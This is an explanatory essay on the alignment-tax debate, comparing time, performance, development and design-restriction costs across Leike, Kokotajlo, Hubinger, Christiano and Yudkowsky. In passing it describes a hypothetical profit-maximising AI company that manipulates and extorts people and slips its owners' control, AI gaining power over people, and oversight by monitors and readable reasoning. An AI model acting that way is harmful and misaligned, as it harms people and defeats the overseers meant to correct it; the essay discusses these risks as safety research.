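# Time, performance and design-restriction costs in the debate over the alignment tax

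## What an alignment tax is and the three ways of paying it

An alignment tax is the extra cost of building an AI system that does what its developers intend, compared with building a similar system without trying to ensure this. Part of the cost is money, but LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum where much of the debate took place, also counts extra developer time, extra computing power and lost performance. In the best case it describes, there is no tax, so the aligned system works as well as the unaligned one and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. In the worst case, aligning the system destroys all its usefulness, so people must choose between an unaligned system and no system. The actual tax is presumably somewhere in between.

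The size of the tax matters because developers compete. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) that companies in a highly competitive market cannot take on a significant tax unless someone enforces common standards. Even a company without rivals has reasons to avoid one, because customers value weaker models less and delaying a release delays sales.

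### Where the term came from

Two people did most to shape the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on keeping advanced AI under control since long before the current boom. In his written debate with Ngo, he introduced himself as someone who thinks alignment is "really actually quite extremely difficult". Paul Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and then moved to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). He is the best-known advocate of prosaic alignment, research that assumes advanced AI will come from roughly today's machine-learning methods. Bergal (2019) interviewed him as a relative optimist in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*. One of his disagreements with MIRI was that he saw no good evidence yet for confident pessimism.

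The idea of an alignment tax seems to be Yudkowsky's, and Christiano brought the name into use. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that an aligned system takes longer to build because it needs extra code and testing, and because its builders cannot do everything the fastest way. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do.) The earliest use quoted in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* is from a 2019 talk in which Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky.

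The meaning of "alignment tax" has shifted towards lost capability. Yudkowsky's page describes a cost in time. Christiano's talk described a gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is competent, and he called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", which sounds much more like lost capability. A reader's summary under *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano's own post about the talk, defines the tax more broadly, as the extra technical cost of safety. But machine-learning researchers mostly adopted the narrower sense of lost capability, and Wiktionary now defines the term only as a cost to capabilities. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) does the same, apart from a passing citation of Leike's wider list.

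Christiano also distinguished between having the will to pay the tax, as LessWrong puts it, and reducing it. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, researchers can reduce it by advancing algorithms they already know how to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. The second approach lets developers keep the designs they have instead of steering the field towards certain designs, as the first does.

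### Compared with what?

The size of the tax is always relative to a baseline, the unaligned system or corner-cutting project used for comparison. Leike's essay contains two baselines, which lead to opposite answers about how large the tax is.

The alignment tax looks small or even negative when an aligned model is compared with a raw pretrained model, which has learned to continue text from an enormous sample of writing but has not yet been trained to help a user. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred it to raw models of similar size. In one comparison, human evaluators on average preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to a raw GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when the raw model had worked examples in its prompt.

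Customers usually choose between finished products rather than between a finished assistant and a raw model. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with more conservative safety restrictions than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had. The restrictions made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, and the rivals spread more widely. Leike presented this only as a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways.

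Suppose two firms both train their models to follow instructions, and only one of them adds strict refusals. The refusals are then the only difference between the two firms' safety training. As Leike conceded, the InstructGPT result leaves out content restrictions, which may carry a tax of their own. The same safety work can therefore look like an advantage when compared with the raw model and a disadvantage when compared with the competitor's.

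There is similar confusion about safety techniques that also make a model more capable. The discussion under *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) considers a hypothetical technique that helps with alignment and improves capability so much that even the greediest company would have to adopt it. The post's defenders would call this a negative tax, but a commenter replied that the term "alignment tax" usually covers only methods that have a net cost. Both usages are coherent, but they set the baseline at different times. If the baseline is set before anyone adopts the technique, its benefit counts as a negative tax. Once every competitor has adopted it, the technique is part of ordinary AI development, and the remaining tax is the cost of the measures that only careful developers take.

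### Months, compute and excluded designs

A *time cost* is the calendar delay before an aligned system is ready, given the same ideas and computing power as the baseline project. It is naturally measured in months. Ordinary software companies also face such delays. In 2002 Microsoft ordered 8,500 engineers to stop development and instead review the existing Windows source code for security. Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, reported that the company had planned a month for the review and needed nearly two. The review also delayed Microsoft's .Net Server products and a test version of its SQL Server database, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Puts Meat Behind Security Push*.

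A *performance cost* is lower capability at fixed compute, or the extra compute needed to make up the loss, and is measured as a percentage. For example, Google (2024) described switching on additional checks in a standard library that the company's C++ programs use heavily. The checks catch a program that reaches outside the memory it should be using. The average performance impact across Google's services was 0.30%. A very small number of components remained exempt, which may be where the checks would have reduced performance most.

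A *design-restriction cost* is what a developer loses by ruling out architectures or training methods that it cannot make safe or cannot check. This loss cannot be reduced to a single number, so the best one can do is list the excluded designs and guess what each would have been worth. For example, Google wants engineers to write new code in memory-safe languages, whose rules prevent memory errors from the start. Adding safety checks to C++ code slows it slightly, but dropping C++ for a new project gives up whatever the engineers could have done with it, and a speed test of the program they write instead will not measure that loss.

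The counterpart in AI might be latent reasoning, which a model does in internal numerical states instead of readable text. A developer that checks its models by reading their written reasoning has a motive to rule out models that reason this way, however capable they are.

Money, labour and compute spent on alignment are a *development cost*, which may or may not cause delay. Microsoft's security effort cost more than $100 million in six months, mostly from halting the engineers' normal work, so the expense and the delay were nearly the same thing. A company that hires extra reviewers to work alongside its programmers might spend as much and still ship on time.

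### Putting a number on lost performance

Leike proposed expressing a performance tax in compute, which can be roughly converted into money. Suppose the unaligned pretrained model scores Z on some capability and the aligned model has a lower score, Z′. The developer can try to make up the difference by using more compute at inference, when the model answers questions. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to get from Z′ back to Z, the tax on that capability is T%.

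One simple way to spend the compute is best-of-n sampling, in which the model produces n answers and a scoring step keeps the best. Leike gives two examples. A model that must always sample twice uses double the compute, so its tax is 100%. For a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks, he calculates the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%.

Leike's second calculation looks like a slip. For 100 tasks, the unaligned model draws 100 samples. The aligned model draws 90 for the tasks where one is enough and 40 for the ten hard ones, for a total of 130, so the tax by Leike's definition is 30%. (His shortcut, applied to the first example, would give 200%.) His argument still holds after the correction, but the ten-point difference matters because he also thought a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

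A more serious limit is that the measure works only when more sampling can recover the lost performance. If alignment training has completely removed an ability, or the model refuses a legitimate request every time, no number of samples will produce the answer, so T has no finite value.

Young instead defined the tax using the geometry of a model's internal representations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, each of which is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in that space. The tax rate, τ, is the squared length of the projection of a unit vector in the safety direction onto the subspace that the capability directions span. With a single capability at an angle α to safety, τ = cos²α. At 90 degrees τ is 0, and developers can improve safety without affecting the capability. At 60 degrees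 τ is 0.25, and for a training change of fixed size, the largest safety gain that leaves the capability unchanged is √(1 − τ), or about 87%, of what the developer could get by ignoring the capability.

The definition is elegant, and a laboratory could in principle use it to estimate the tax before doing any alignment training. But squaring the projection removes its sign, so τ equals 1 both when safety and capability point in exactly opposite directions, where every gain in one is a loss in the other, and when they point in the same direction and improve together. Young interprets τ = 1 as meaning that any safety gain requires a capability loss, which is true only when the directions are opposite. The theory has also not yet been tested. Young offers earlier experiments as illustrations and explicitly not as evidence.

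### Three classifications, and a cost without a heading

Leike's inference measure covers one of the three taxes in his classification. *Performance taxes* are regressions against an unaligned baseline. *Development taxes* are researcher time, compute and payments for human feedback, and his rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. *Time-to-deployment taxes* are the wall-clock time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. This was about nine months for GPT-3 and no more than three by the time he wrote. This measure excludes any delay before or during pretraining, whereas Yudkowsky compared whole projects from start to finish.

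Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) classifies the same costs by how they affect a system's ability to compete with its rivals. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if its makers can create it as soon as the others or not much later. Kokotajlo drew the distinction because different kinds of race reward different kinds of competitiveness, which he illustrated with three imagined futures. All three comparisons are with competing systems rather than the developer's own raw model. Leike uses extra inference compute to measure a performance tax, whereas under Kokotajlo's definitions a system that matches its rivals by running longer is less cost-competitive.

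*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a training procedure without losing that lead, meaning the time it would take the next project to catch up and build the same thing. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished product would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. Delay and expense both fall under training competitiveness, since either can use up a lead.

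| Kind of cost | Leike, December 2022 | Kokotajlo, March 2020 | Hubinger, May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Time-to-deployment tax (after pretraining only) | Date competitiveness | Training competitiveness |
| Performance | Performance tax | Performance competitiveness, or cost competitiveness if extra compute makes up the loss | Performance competitiveness |
| Development | Development tax | Cost competitiveness | Training competitiveness |
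| Design restriction | No heading; a performance tax, but only against a model the developer chose not to build | No heading; date competitiveness | No heading; training or performance competitiveness, depending on the restriction |

None of the three treats design restriction as a separate category, and they would classify it differently. Leike's scheme leaves it out almost entirely, because he compares an aligned model with the pretrained model it came from, and the two have the same architecture. A laboratory could give up the most capable design it knows, align a weaker one without losing performance, and truthfully report a performance tax of zero.

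Kokotajlo would count the alignment tax mainly as delay. He suspected that the case for prosaic alignment comes down to the possibility that only prosaic AI will be date-competitive, meaning ready as soon as competing systems. On that view, a developer who leaves today's methods to look for something easier to align will finish later than competitors.

Hubinger discusses different design restrictions under different headings. One of his eleven proposals, microscope AI, gives up AI agents. Developers train a model only to predict data, use transparency tools to learn what it has discovered, and leave the decisions to people. Another, STEM AI, confines training to science, engineering and mathematics so that the model never learns to model human beings. Hubinger discusses what both proposals give up under performance competitiveness, because the resulting systems may be too limited for the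 jobs people want done. But he discusses the need for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, under training competitiveness. He argues that if powerful AI turns out to require it, the lower cost of simple language modelling is irrelevant. The disadvantage of ruling out reinforcement learning on safety grounds would therefore fall under the same heading as an ordinary delay.

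## The low-tax thesis: aligned AI should be as efficient and as free in design as any other

Christiano listed design restrictions among the costs of alignment three years before Kokotajlo and Hubinger published their classifications. In February 2017 he proposed that alignment researchers look for methods that are secure, scalable and competitive. A secure method works even in the worst case. A scalable method keeps working as learning algorithms become much more powerful. With a competitive method, a developer gives up almost nothing compared with building the most capable AI it can.

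Christiano pointed out that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so the only question is how much a developer has to sacrifice. Ideally, developers would sacrifice almost nothing. They would not need extra engineering for each subject the AI deals with, and aligned AI would not need much more data or computation than unaligned AI. The alignment method also would not force developers to use particular techniques or restrict their choices in other ways.

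A method that depends on doctors writing safety rules for medical questions and engineers writing separate ones for bridges fails the first of these requirements, because every new use of the AI requires more work. A method that works only on models without reinforcement learning fails the last one, even if it adds no running costs. Together, the requirements cover development, performance and design-restriction costs. Christiano did not list calendar delay, although extra engineering takes time.

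Christiano's baseline was also more demanding than the one Leike later used. He compared aligned AI with the best AI that anyone could build by any means, so when a laboratory abandons its best design, the alignment tax includes all the capability it gives up.

### The shrinking-share test

Christiano did not expect alignment to be free. He would count a method as a success if its additional costs were *sublinear*, meaning that the fraction of resources developers must spend on alignment research and run-time overhead (extra computation each time someone uses the system) falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. In an online discussion of his research, he briefly suggested a stricter standard, a fixed amount of work however large the project, but withdrew it as too strong.

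An invented example with three alignment methods shows what the test requires. Suppose that more powerful systems need larger budgets. The "square-root" method costs the square root of the total budget, the "flat-rate" method always costs 2% of it, and the "slow" method costs the budget divided by the number of zeros in it.

| Total budget | Square-root method | Flat-rate method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|---|
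| 100 | 10 (10%) | 2 (2%) | 50 (50%) |
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 200 (2%) | 2,500 (25%) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 20,000 (2%) | about 167,000 (17%) |

The square-root method passes. It uses a hundred times as many units in the last row as in the first, but the budget is ten thousand times as large, so its share falls from 10% to 0.1%. The flat-rate method fails, although it uses the least of the three until the budget reaches 2,500. A method can also fail even if its share falls. One that uses 5 units plus 5% of the budget fails because its share starts at 10% and levels off just above 5%.

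The slow method passes Christiano's test because its share eventually approaches zero, but the budget would have to reach 10 billion before the share fell to 10%. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, so a method could pass the test and still be useless to any developer for a very long time. A permanent 2% tax fails the test, though it seems unlikely to decide many races. Because the test describes the long run, predicting whether rivals would adopt a method for their next system also requires knowing how large the tax is now.

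Run-time overhead is probably the harder part to reduce. Developers can do a piece of research once and use the result in many systems, but the overhead recurs with every answer. If a method makes the model answer every question twice, the second answer will always take half of the computation, however powerful the model becomes. A separate checking program takes a smaller share as the main model grows, provided the program can stay the same size. If it has to grow in step with the main model to follow what the model is doing, its share stays the same.

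Competitiveness here depends on scalability. Christiano expected hand-written reward functions (the rules that score an AI's behaviour during reinforcement learning) to stop working once the AI became sophisticated enough. Researchers would then have to keep repairing their alignment methods as learning improved. He could accept that if the repairs took modest effort compared with investment in capabilities, but he thought it very easy to be over-optimistic in advance about how much effort they would take.

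### A forbidden technique has no known price

Christiano gave two reasons for holding researchers to such a strict standard. One was that people can easily tell when a method is plausibly competitive, but can hardly ever tell how uncompetitive an uncompetitive one will be. For example, if an alignment method works only when developers never use technique X, it is clearly not competitive in general. But to estimate how uncompetitive it will be, researchers would have to predict how useful X will become, what developers will combine it with, and how good the substitutes will be, perhaps ten years ahead.

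People who are unsure how much of a disadvantage it will be to forbid a technique tend to decide that the disadvantage will probably be tolerable, and Christiano thought they would often be wrong. If an alignment method forbids no techniques, nobody has to make that forecast. He also wanted methods that work with many techniques because a method that works with every design researchers can foresee is more likely to work with designs they can't.

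The argument is strong for design restrictions, because researchers can check today whether a method forbids something. It is weaker for overhead, because the claim that a method's share of resources will converge towards zero is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet, and researchers could also be too optimistic about that. Christiano's standard does not remove the guesswork about overhead, but it does require researchers to state their assumptions.

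### Why costly methods need everyone's agreement

The other reason is competition. Developers cannot safely adopt an uncompetitive method on their own, because by default the most efficient systems will then belong to whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Governments could require everyone to use the method, but Christiano thought this would be difficult within one country and harder between countries, since a country that held back its own AI industry might be overtaken by a less careful one.

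In November 2016 he had described how such an agreement could break down. His example was an automated company trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its profit. It might begin by making cheaper goods than its human competitors, but with enough ability it could also influence government policy, or manipulate and extort people. Its shareholders would benefit for as long as they controlled its hardware and reward signal, and existing laws would be adequate while such companies were weak. Neither the shareholders' control nor the law would be reliable once the companies became much more powerful than their owners and the police.

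People could respond by agreeing to deploy only AI systems they had weakened enough to control. But then anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and if the unrestricted systems were very powerful, a few defectors might rapidly overtake everyone else. Christiano compared the problem to that of nuclear weapons. He thought people would probably manage it, but with a significant risk of failure, which would be greater if AI progress were unusually fast or international politics unusually tense. He also did not think developers could agree to stop at human-level performance, because the agreement would last only as long as everyone with access to AI kept to it.

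How long an agreement has to hold depends on the size of the handicap. Suppose careful developers control 99% of the world's AI resources, reckless ones control 1%, and both reinvest everything they earn. If the careful developers grow by 30% a year and the reckless ones double every year, the reckless ones catch up in just under eleven years. If the reckless ones grow by 33% a year, catching up takes about 200 years. These growth rates are made up, and a small handicap would matter much sooner in a market where customers all move to a slightly better product. But they illustrate why Christiano wanted to reduce the handicap even if nobody could eliminate it. A smaller handicap gives governments more time to notice defectors and respond.

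He did expect society to be able and willing to accept some tax. In his conversation with Bergal, he argued that people's lack of concern about AI now does not mean they will be unconcerned when AI is closer to human level, and in 2022 he predicted that concern would lead to months of delay, or one to two years in a typical bad case. The low-tax thesis therefore requires only that the tax be lower than developers and governments will accept, not that it be exactly zero. Since nobody knows how much they will accept, researchers should aim for the lowest tax they can achieve.

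### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano put these ideas in terms of a tax in *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), the published version of his 2019 talk. He first separated alignment from competence. In his sense, an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what people want, even if it makes mistakes. He thought competence might well improve with time, but alignment would remain a problem even as AI became more sophisticated.

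Separating alignment from competence makes the tax smaller. Alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised Christiano's talk under the title *AI alignment landscape*, noted that Christiano applied the tax only to alignment. It excludes work that makes an AI more competent, which developers have commercial reasons to do anyway. Shah broadly agreed with this separation. He hoped that an AI with the right motivation would check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, which would make the reliability of its other abilities less important for safety.

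In practice, it may be hard to separate the alignment tax from ordinary development costs. Shah added that developers may still need verification, transparency tools and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to make the model fail) to make sure the alignment is reliable. A company might use the same round of adversarial training to stop its model from deceiving users and from making arithmetic errors. How much of that training counts as alignment tax depends on how much of it the company would have done anyway.

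Getting developers to accept the tax is mostly a matter of policy and persuasion. Individual developers might decide that the tax is worth accepting, or a group might agree to accept it together. Shah's example of better coordination was the debate over whether OpenAI should publish its language model GPT-2. Concern about the release gave researchers an opportunity to develop ways of detecting machine-written text, which is the kind of extra technical work that Christiano's tax covers. It also helped them coordinate on when not to release a model.

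Reducing the tax is technical work, and Christiano described a choice between advancing AI that is easy to align and making existing AI easier to align. He illustrated it with two kinds of system. One has beliefs about the world that people can read, and acts on those beliefs in ways they understand. The other is a black box that its makers have optimised until it performs well. Someone who thinks the readable system is easier to align can reduce the tax by helping it catch up with the black box. Christiano said that many academics take this view and that it is roughly MIRI's.

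Suppose the readable system currently needs five times as much computing power as the black box to do the same job. Cutting that to twice as much would reduce the tax, but a developer who chose the readable system would still get only half as much work from the same computers. The design-restriction cost disappears only when the readable system matches the black box, and competing systems will be improving in the meantime, very likely with far more funding.

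### An aligned version of each algorithm

Christiano preferred to start from whatever algorithms developers were already using. In the discussion of his research, he described the goal as a general recipe for each line of AI research. For a programme that looks for better neural networks and training methods and runs the results on more and more hardware, the recipe would use that hardware, type of network and training algorithm to build an aligned AI that could compete with whatever the programme would otherwise have produced. The extra effort would be sublinear in the effort put into the programme.

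With such a recipe, developers choose their design first and align it afterwards. They never have to reject a design because it is hard to align, so the design-restriction cost is zero. The only remaining cost is that of applying the recipe, which the shrinking-share test measures.

Prosaic alignment rests on the same reasoning. Christiano argued in 2016 that people might build AGI by scaling up known learning methods, without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance above 10%, a cautious estimate made before large language models existed. Even if AGI did need new ideas, he expected it to use many of the same techniques, so work on aligning those techniques would not be wasted.

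Christiano thought researchers could work on alignment before they knew the details of how AGI would be designed. Suppose there are four equally likely designs for AGI, and each needs an entirely different approach to alignment. Researchers who pick one today have a 25% chance of picking the right one, so knowing the answer in advance would make them at most four times as productive. In general, their productivity would rise by a factor of at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely design. He thought the details most likely to matter were large-scale choices of architecture, and that there were relatively few of those.

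Some researchers, especially at MIRI, believed that nobody could align prosaic AGI and that safe AI would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to justify confidence that a problem has no solution, because doing so means ruling out every possible solution. He had not seen an argument for impossibility that was anywhere near rigorous enough.

But Christiano did not claim that the recipe exists. He suspected that it was possible for some research programmes and not for others. One possible counterexample was a translation system that models how a person judges translations, then searches for the translation that the modelled person would rate highest. A powerful search might presumably find text that exploits quirks in the model instead of translating well. Christiano said that this could well be an insurmountable obstruction, in which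 case his most ambitious goal was impossible.

Christiano's correspondent also objected that researchers might find a recipe for aligning programme A and another for programme B, and still have none for a system that combines the two. For example, A might be a new type of network and B a new way of training, with the dangerous behaviour appearing only when a developer uses both. The correspondent concluded that one would have to treat all of the world's AI research as a single programme. Christiano planned to work up to that by aligning A, then B, then the combination, prioritising the combinations developers seemed most likely to deploy. He expected anyone who could handle A and B separately to often be able to handle them together, but admitted the plan had little chance without new theoretical concepts.

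So developers have complete freedom in design only where researchers find a recipe. Otherwise, they must give up the design or accept the risk, and by Christiano's own argument nobody will know in advance how much they would lose by giving it up. He thought a clear demonstration that a design was dangerous would still help, because it might persuade developers to choose another or to agree on other precautions.

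### Are the criteria too strict?

Shah doubted the whole set of criteria because they seemed to him very difficult to satisfy and not strictly necessary for a good outcome. He described Christiano's strategy as aiming for something known to be sufficient and relaxing the requirements only after finding a fundamental obstacle. But even if the requirements are impossible to meet, researchers may never find that out.

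His example was about security. Researchers might spend years trying to build an AI that they can show is robust, without succeeding or learning why they can't. Meanwhile, the systems developers train might turn out to be robust enough that none fails catastrophically, which would make much of the research unnecessary. Similarly, researchers working on competitiveness might spend years trying to eliminate a flat 2% overhead that every developer would have gladly accepted.

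Christiano had anticipated the complaint that he was asking for too much, and gave two reasons for persisting. First, it is very hard to say in advance what is possible, and he saw no fundamental obstruction yet, so he thought there was a significant chance that researchers could meet the criteria or would need to weaken them only slightly. Second, if there was an obstruction, he wanted to understand it in detail so that researchers could work on better-chosen goals and governments could prepare institutions to cope with AI that cannot be made both safe and competitive. He also thought that AI researchers would probably need very strong evidence of impossibility before they seriously shifted to a different approach.

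Shah's objection weakens the second of these reasons most, because understanding an obstruction helps only if someone finds it. Christiano expected a definite answer for each type of algorithm, either a way to align it or an argument that nobody can. Shah did not see why there had to be one. He suspected that theory and experiments would improve researchers' intuitions about what is difficult without giving them that sort of firm knowledge. He was not confident of this, because he could think of a few cases in which conceptual work had been very important.

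## The safe-lead view: a careful project takes longer, so it must start ahead

Yudkowsky expected careful developers to lose time even if alignment turned out to be easy in theory. He wrote *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* for people who already accepted the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an extremely intelligent AI can have almost any goal. If the thesis is true, giving an AGI good goals takes extra work, and he was puzzled that these readers expected that work to add so little development time.

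Yudkowsky compared two projects that have the same ideas about how to build AGI and similar computing power. The careful project hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%, and it builds an aligned advanced AI. The careless project takes every possible shortcut and builds an unaligned superintelligence. He proposed that the careful project will normally need at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. Serial time is the time a chain of steps takes when each must wait for the one before, so hiring more people doesn't necessarily shorten it.

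If the careless project takes *T* years, the minimum delay is therefore the smaller of *T*/2 and two years.

| Careless project | Half of that time | Minimum delay | Careful project | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 6 months | 1.5 years | 50% |
| 4 years | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years | 50% |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2 years | 12 years | 20% |

For projects of more than four years, the two-year limit applies, so the minimum delay becomes a smaller percentage of the project's length as that length grows. But Yudkowsky did not say when a project begins. For a company that does AI research for nine years and then spends one year building an AGI, the minimum delay is six months if only the final year counts as the project and two years if the whole decade does.

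The proposition is weaker than it might seem. It requires only a 25% chance of success, so the project would probably fail, and a developer who wanted better odds would presumably need longer. It also doesn't require the two finished systems to be equally capable, so any capability the careful project gives up does not count against it.

Yudkowsky applied the same rule to new kinds of secure software in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue from 2017. Coral, the security expert, calls the rule "a very, very optimistic lower bound".

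### Is 50% normal for safe engineering?

Yudkowsky listed six requirements that he thought would each normally add at least 50% to development time. They are safety of any kind, working in new situations that nobody can test in advance, withstanding strong forces, avoiding even one catastrophic failure, withstanding strong optimisation pressure (which can push a system into states its designers never considered), and matching complicated details of what the user wants. An aligned AGI arguably has to meet all six. He thought a system that had to meet even two of them would need extraordinary luck not to take 50% longer.

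His examples include space probes, which engineers cannot fix after launch, and surgery, which he thought would go much faster if the patients were large plants and it was fine to kill 10% of them. He treated these comparisons as obvious and didn't give schedules for similar projects done with and without care. The examples are good evidence that safety takes extra work, but they only weakly support any particular percentage.

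Some of these comparisons also use the wrong baseline. Yudkowsky wrote that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. But a careless rocket company has to do much of the same work, because it cannot sell rockets that explode on the launch pad. A careless AI company would likewise have to do whatever it takes to make its system seem to work.

In the dialogue, Amber, an investor in a company that builds trading drones, asks whether ordinary bugs would stop careless programmers from finishing anything. Coral answers that programmers often fix the bugs that show up in ordinary testing, then ship a product with security holes that appear only when somebody attacks it. An AI company could likewise fix everything that goes wrong in its tests and leave the problems that will appear only when the AI is more powerful.

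Amber also suggests that good security practices might make the whole project cleaner and therefore faster. Coral replies that a team with the same tools and knowledge can always make a fast, careful method faster by leaving out the checks. This is a good argument that the careful project won't finish first, but it doesn't show how far behind it will be, since the checks might take only two weeks.

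Yudkowsky gives more specific examples from software, including OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security. He guessed that its developers spend far more than 50% extra time approving each element of the code. Coral adds that OpenBSD can do less than a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, can do, because its developers can't review all the code that would require. They limit the delay by building a smaller system, so comparing only completion dates would miss the features users lose.

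Another example is NASA, which Yudkowsky said had written almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line. Fishman's *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996) describes the 260 people who wrote the space shuttle's flight software. The last three versions each had 420,000 lines and one error, while a commercial program of similar complexity would have had about 5,000 errors. *Writing the Right Stuff, in the 21st Century*, a later commentary, considers Fishman's article sensationalised but quotes its cost figures. The group spent $35 million a year, and about a third of its process came before coding began. The specifications for one change of 6,366 lines ran to 2,500 pages.

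The shuttle is good evidence that people can write extremely reliable software if they spend enough on it. The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) also says that the developers had to design for safety from the outset. But most of these figures measure development costs in money and labour, not time. The long specification phase suggests a delay, because programmers had to wait for it, but nobody built the same software less carefully, so there is no schedule to compare it with.

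### More work or more time?

COCOMO II (USC 1997), a standard model for estimating software projects, can be used to estimate how much time extra work adds. It estimates effort from the size of a program, then multiplies it by a factor for each of several characteristics, such as how reliable the program has to be. The estimated schedule is based on roughly the cube root of the effort.

The version of the model in *COCOMO Quick Reference* sets the reliability factor at 0.82 for very low reliability and 1.26 for very high. Going from the lowest rating to the highest therefore multiplies effort by 1.26 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.54. The schedule formula raises effort to a power between 0.28 and about 0.34, so 54% more work takes only 13–16% more calendar time.

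In COCOMO II, the schedule grows more slowly than the work because larger projects employ more people. If the careful project has the same number of people, working at the same rate, 54% more work takes 54% longer. Coral's version of the rule gives both projects identical people, and on that assumption COCOMO II's estimate almost exactly matches Yudkowsky's. If the careful project can hire freely, a 50% delay would require roughly three to four times as much work.

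We can't infer much about AGI directly from either result, because the model describes ordinary software projects. But the model does show that Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on how much of the extra work people can do in parallel. A company with plenty of money could hire a second team to write monitoring tools while the first team trains an AI, but nobody could test the finished AI until training ended.

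### Engineers usually know what they are building

The comparisons have another weakness, which might make 50% too low. *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI?* is an essay by an alignment researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering company. Colleagues there built things like guidance systems for nuclear missiles and knew exactly what each part had to do. For example, a sensor might have to report a measurement every so many milliseconds, with noise within a stated limit.

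No one could write such a specification for an AGI that founds and runs a company. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, he couldn't have specified how to run a cloud-computing business, because that kind of business did not exist yet. An AGI would be valuable because it could work out things its owners had not thought of.

A commenter replied that AI companies already write long specifications of how their models should behave, for example when someone asks for medical advice or a bioweapon. Another suggested starting with narrow tasks, such as making a model resist certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time. The essay's author thought this could produce systems that are reliable in familiar conditions but not in new ones, like a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm indoor track but almost never in cold rain.

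The space-probe comparison still holds in one respect. The engineers could test parts of a solar probe for heat and radiation, but their sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's corona. Developers can also run safe tests on an AGI, but AGIs have to behave well the first time they have a real opportunity to take power from people. The engineers' methods may not transfer, though, and if developers first have to invent a way of specifying what they want, the delay could be much longer than anything in COCOMO II.

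### Strengthening every part

Yudkowsky's other argument, which does not rely on comparisons with particular industries, is that when people build things they do not fully understand, the ones that work are usually much stronger than they need to be. Some Roman bridges have stood for two thousand years, probably far longer than their builders intended. Without a very deep understanding of AGI, its builders won't know in advance which part will come closest to failing, so they have to over-engineer every part. He compared this to the Space Shuttle's O-rings, the seals whose failure destroyed *Challenger*. Nobody could have strengthened only the O-rings without knowing that they were the part that would fail.

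Suppose an AI system has 50 parts, one of them is dangerously weak, and strengthening a part takes a week. A team that knows which part is weak needs one week, but a team that doesn't know has to strengthen all the parts, which takes 50 weeks. Five groups working independently could finish in ten weeks, but they would still do 50 weeks of work. Not knowing which part is weak therefore certainly increases the development cost, and it increases the time cost to the extent that people can't divide up the work.

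Yudkowsky also thought his critics were too optimistic about schedules, which is a common mistake. In an experiment he recalled, students gave practically the same forecasts when asked for the average case as when asked for the best case, and the results were usually slightly worse than even their worst-case forecasts. But careless developers are optimistic too, so this bias alone doesn't show that the careful project will fall behind.

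Yudkowsky's example from the history of AI is more useful. Early researchers supposedly gave computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer project, and it proved far harder than that. He allowed that a sufficiently advanced AGI might solve problems like vision without extra work by its developers. By the orthogonality thesis, though, it would not acquire good goals that way, so the careful project has an additional new AI problem to solve, and such problems tend to take longer than people expect.

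### What the careful project would do differently

Yudkowsky then listed precautions that he imagined might take extra time. He counted them all as extra time, but several are restrictions on the design or ways of running the AI more slowly.

| Main kind of cost | Precautions on Yudkowsky's list |
|---|---|
| Time | Building the parts that give the AI real values and not just a reward signal; building monitoring tools, including a separate AI that inspects the first; stopping to find the cause whenever something strange happens; somewhat more testing |
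| Design restriction | Letting the AI optimise only small pieces of itself; not using a huge neural network wherever programmers must be able to see what the system is doing; changing each new optimisation method until it keeps to limited tasks |
| Performance | Having people approve every major event, so nobody can run the system at full speed; giving minor goals few resources and confining them to one subject; questioning the AI at length before it acts, while programmers slow it down to inspect its thoughts |
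| Development | Doing without commercial cloud computing, because the company doesn't trust the provider with its code |

Design restrictions become delays if programmers can make up for them by working longer. For example, a careless company can let its AI improve itself, while a careful company has to write the same improvements by hand. But if the careful company's programmers don't know how to replace a huge neural network with something they understand, extra time may not produce a replacement. The company then has to do without what the network could do, or wait for a discovery.

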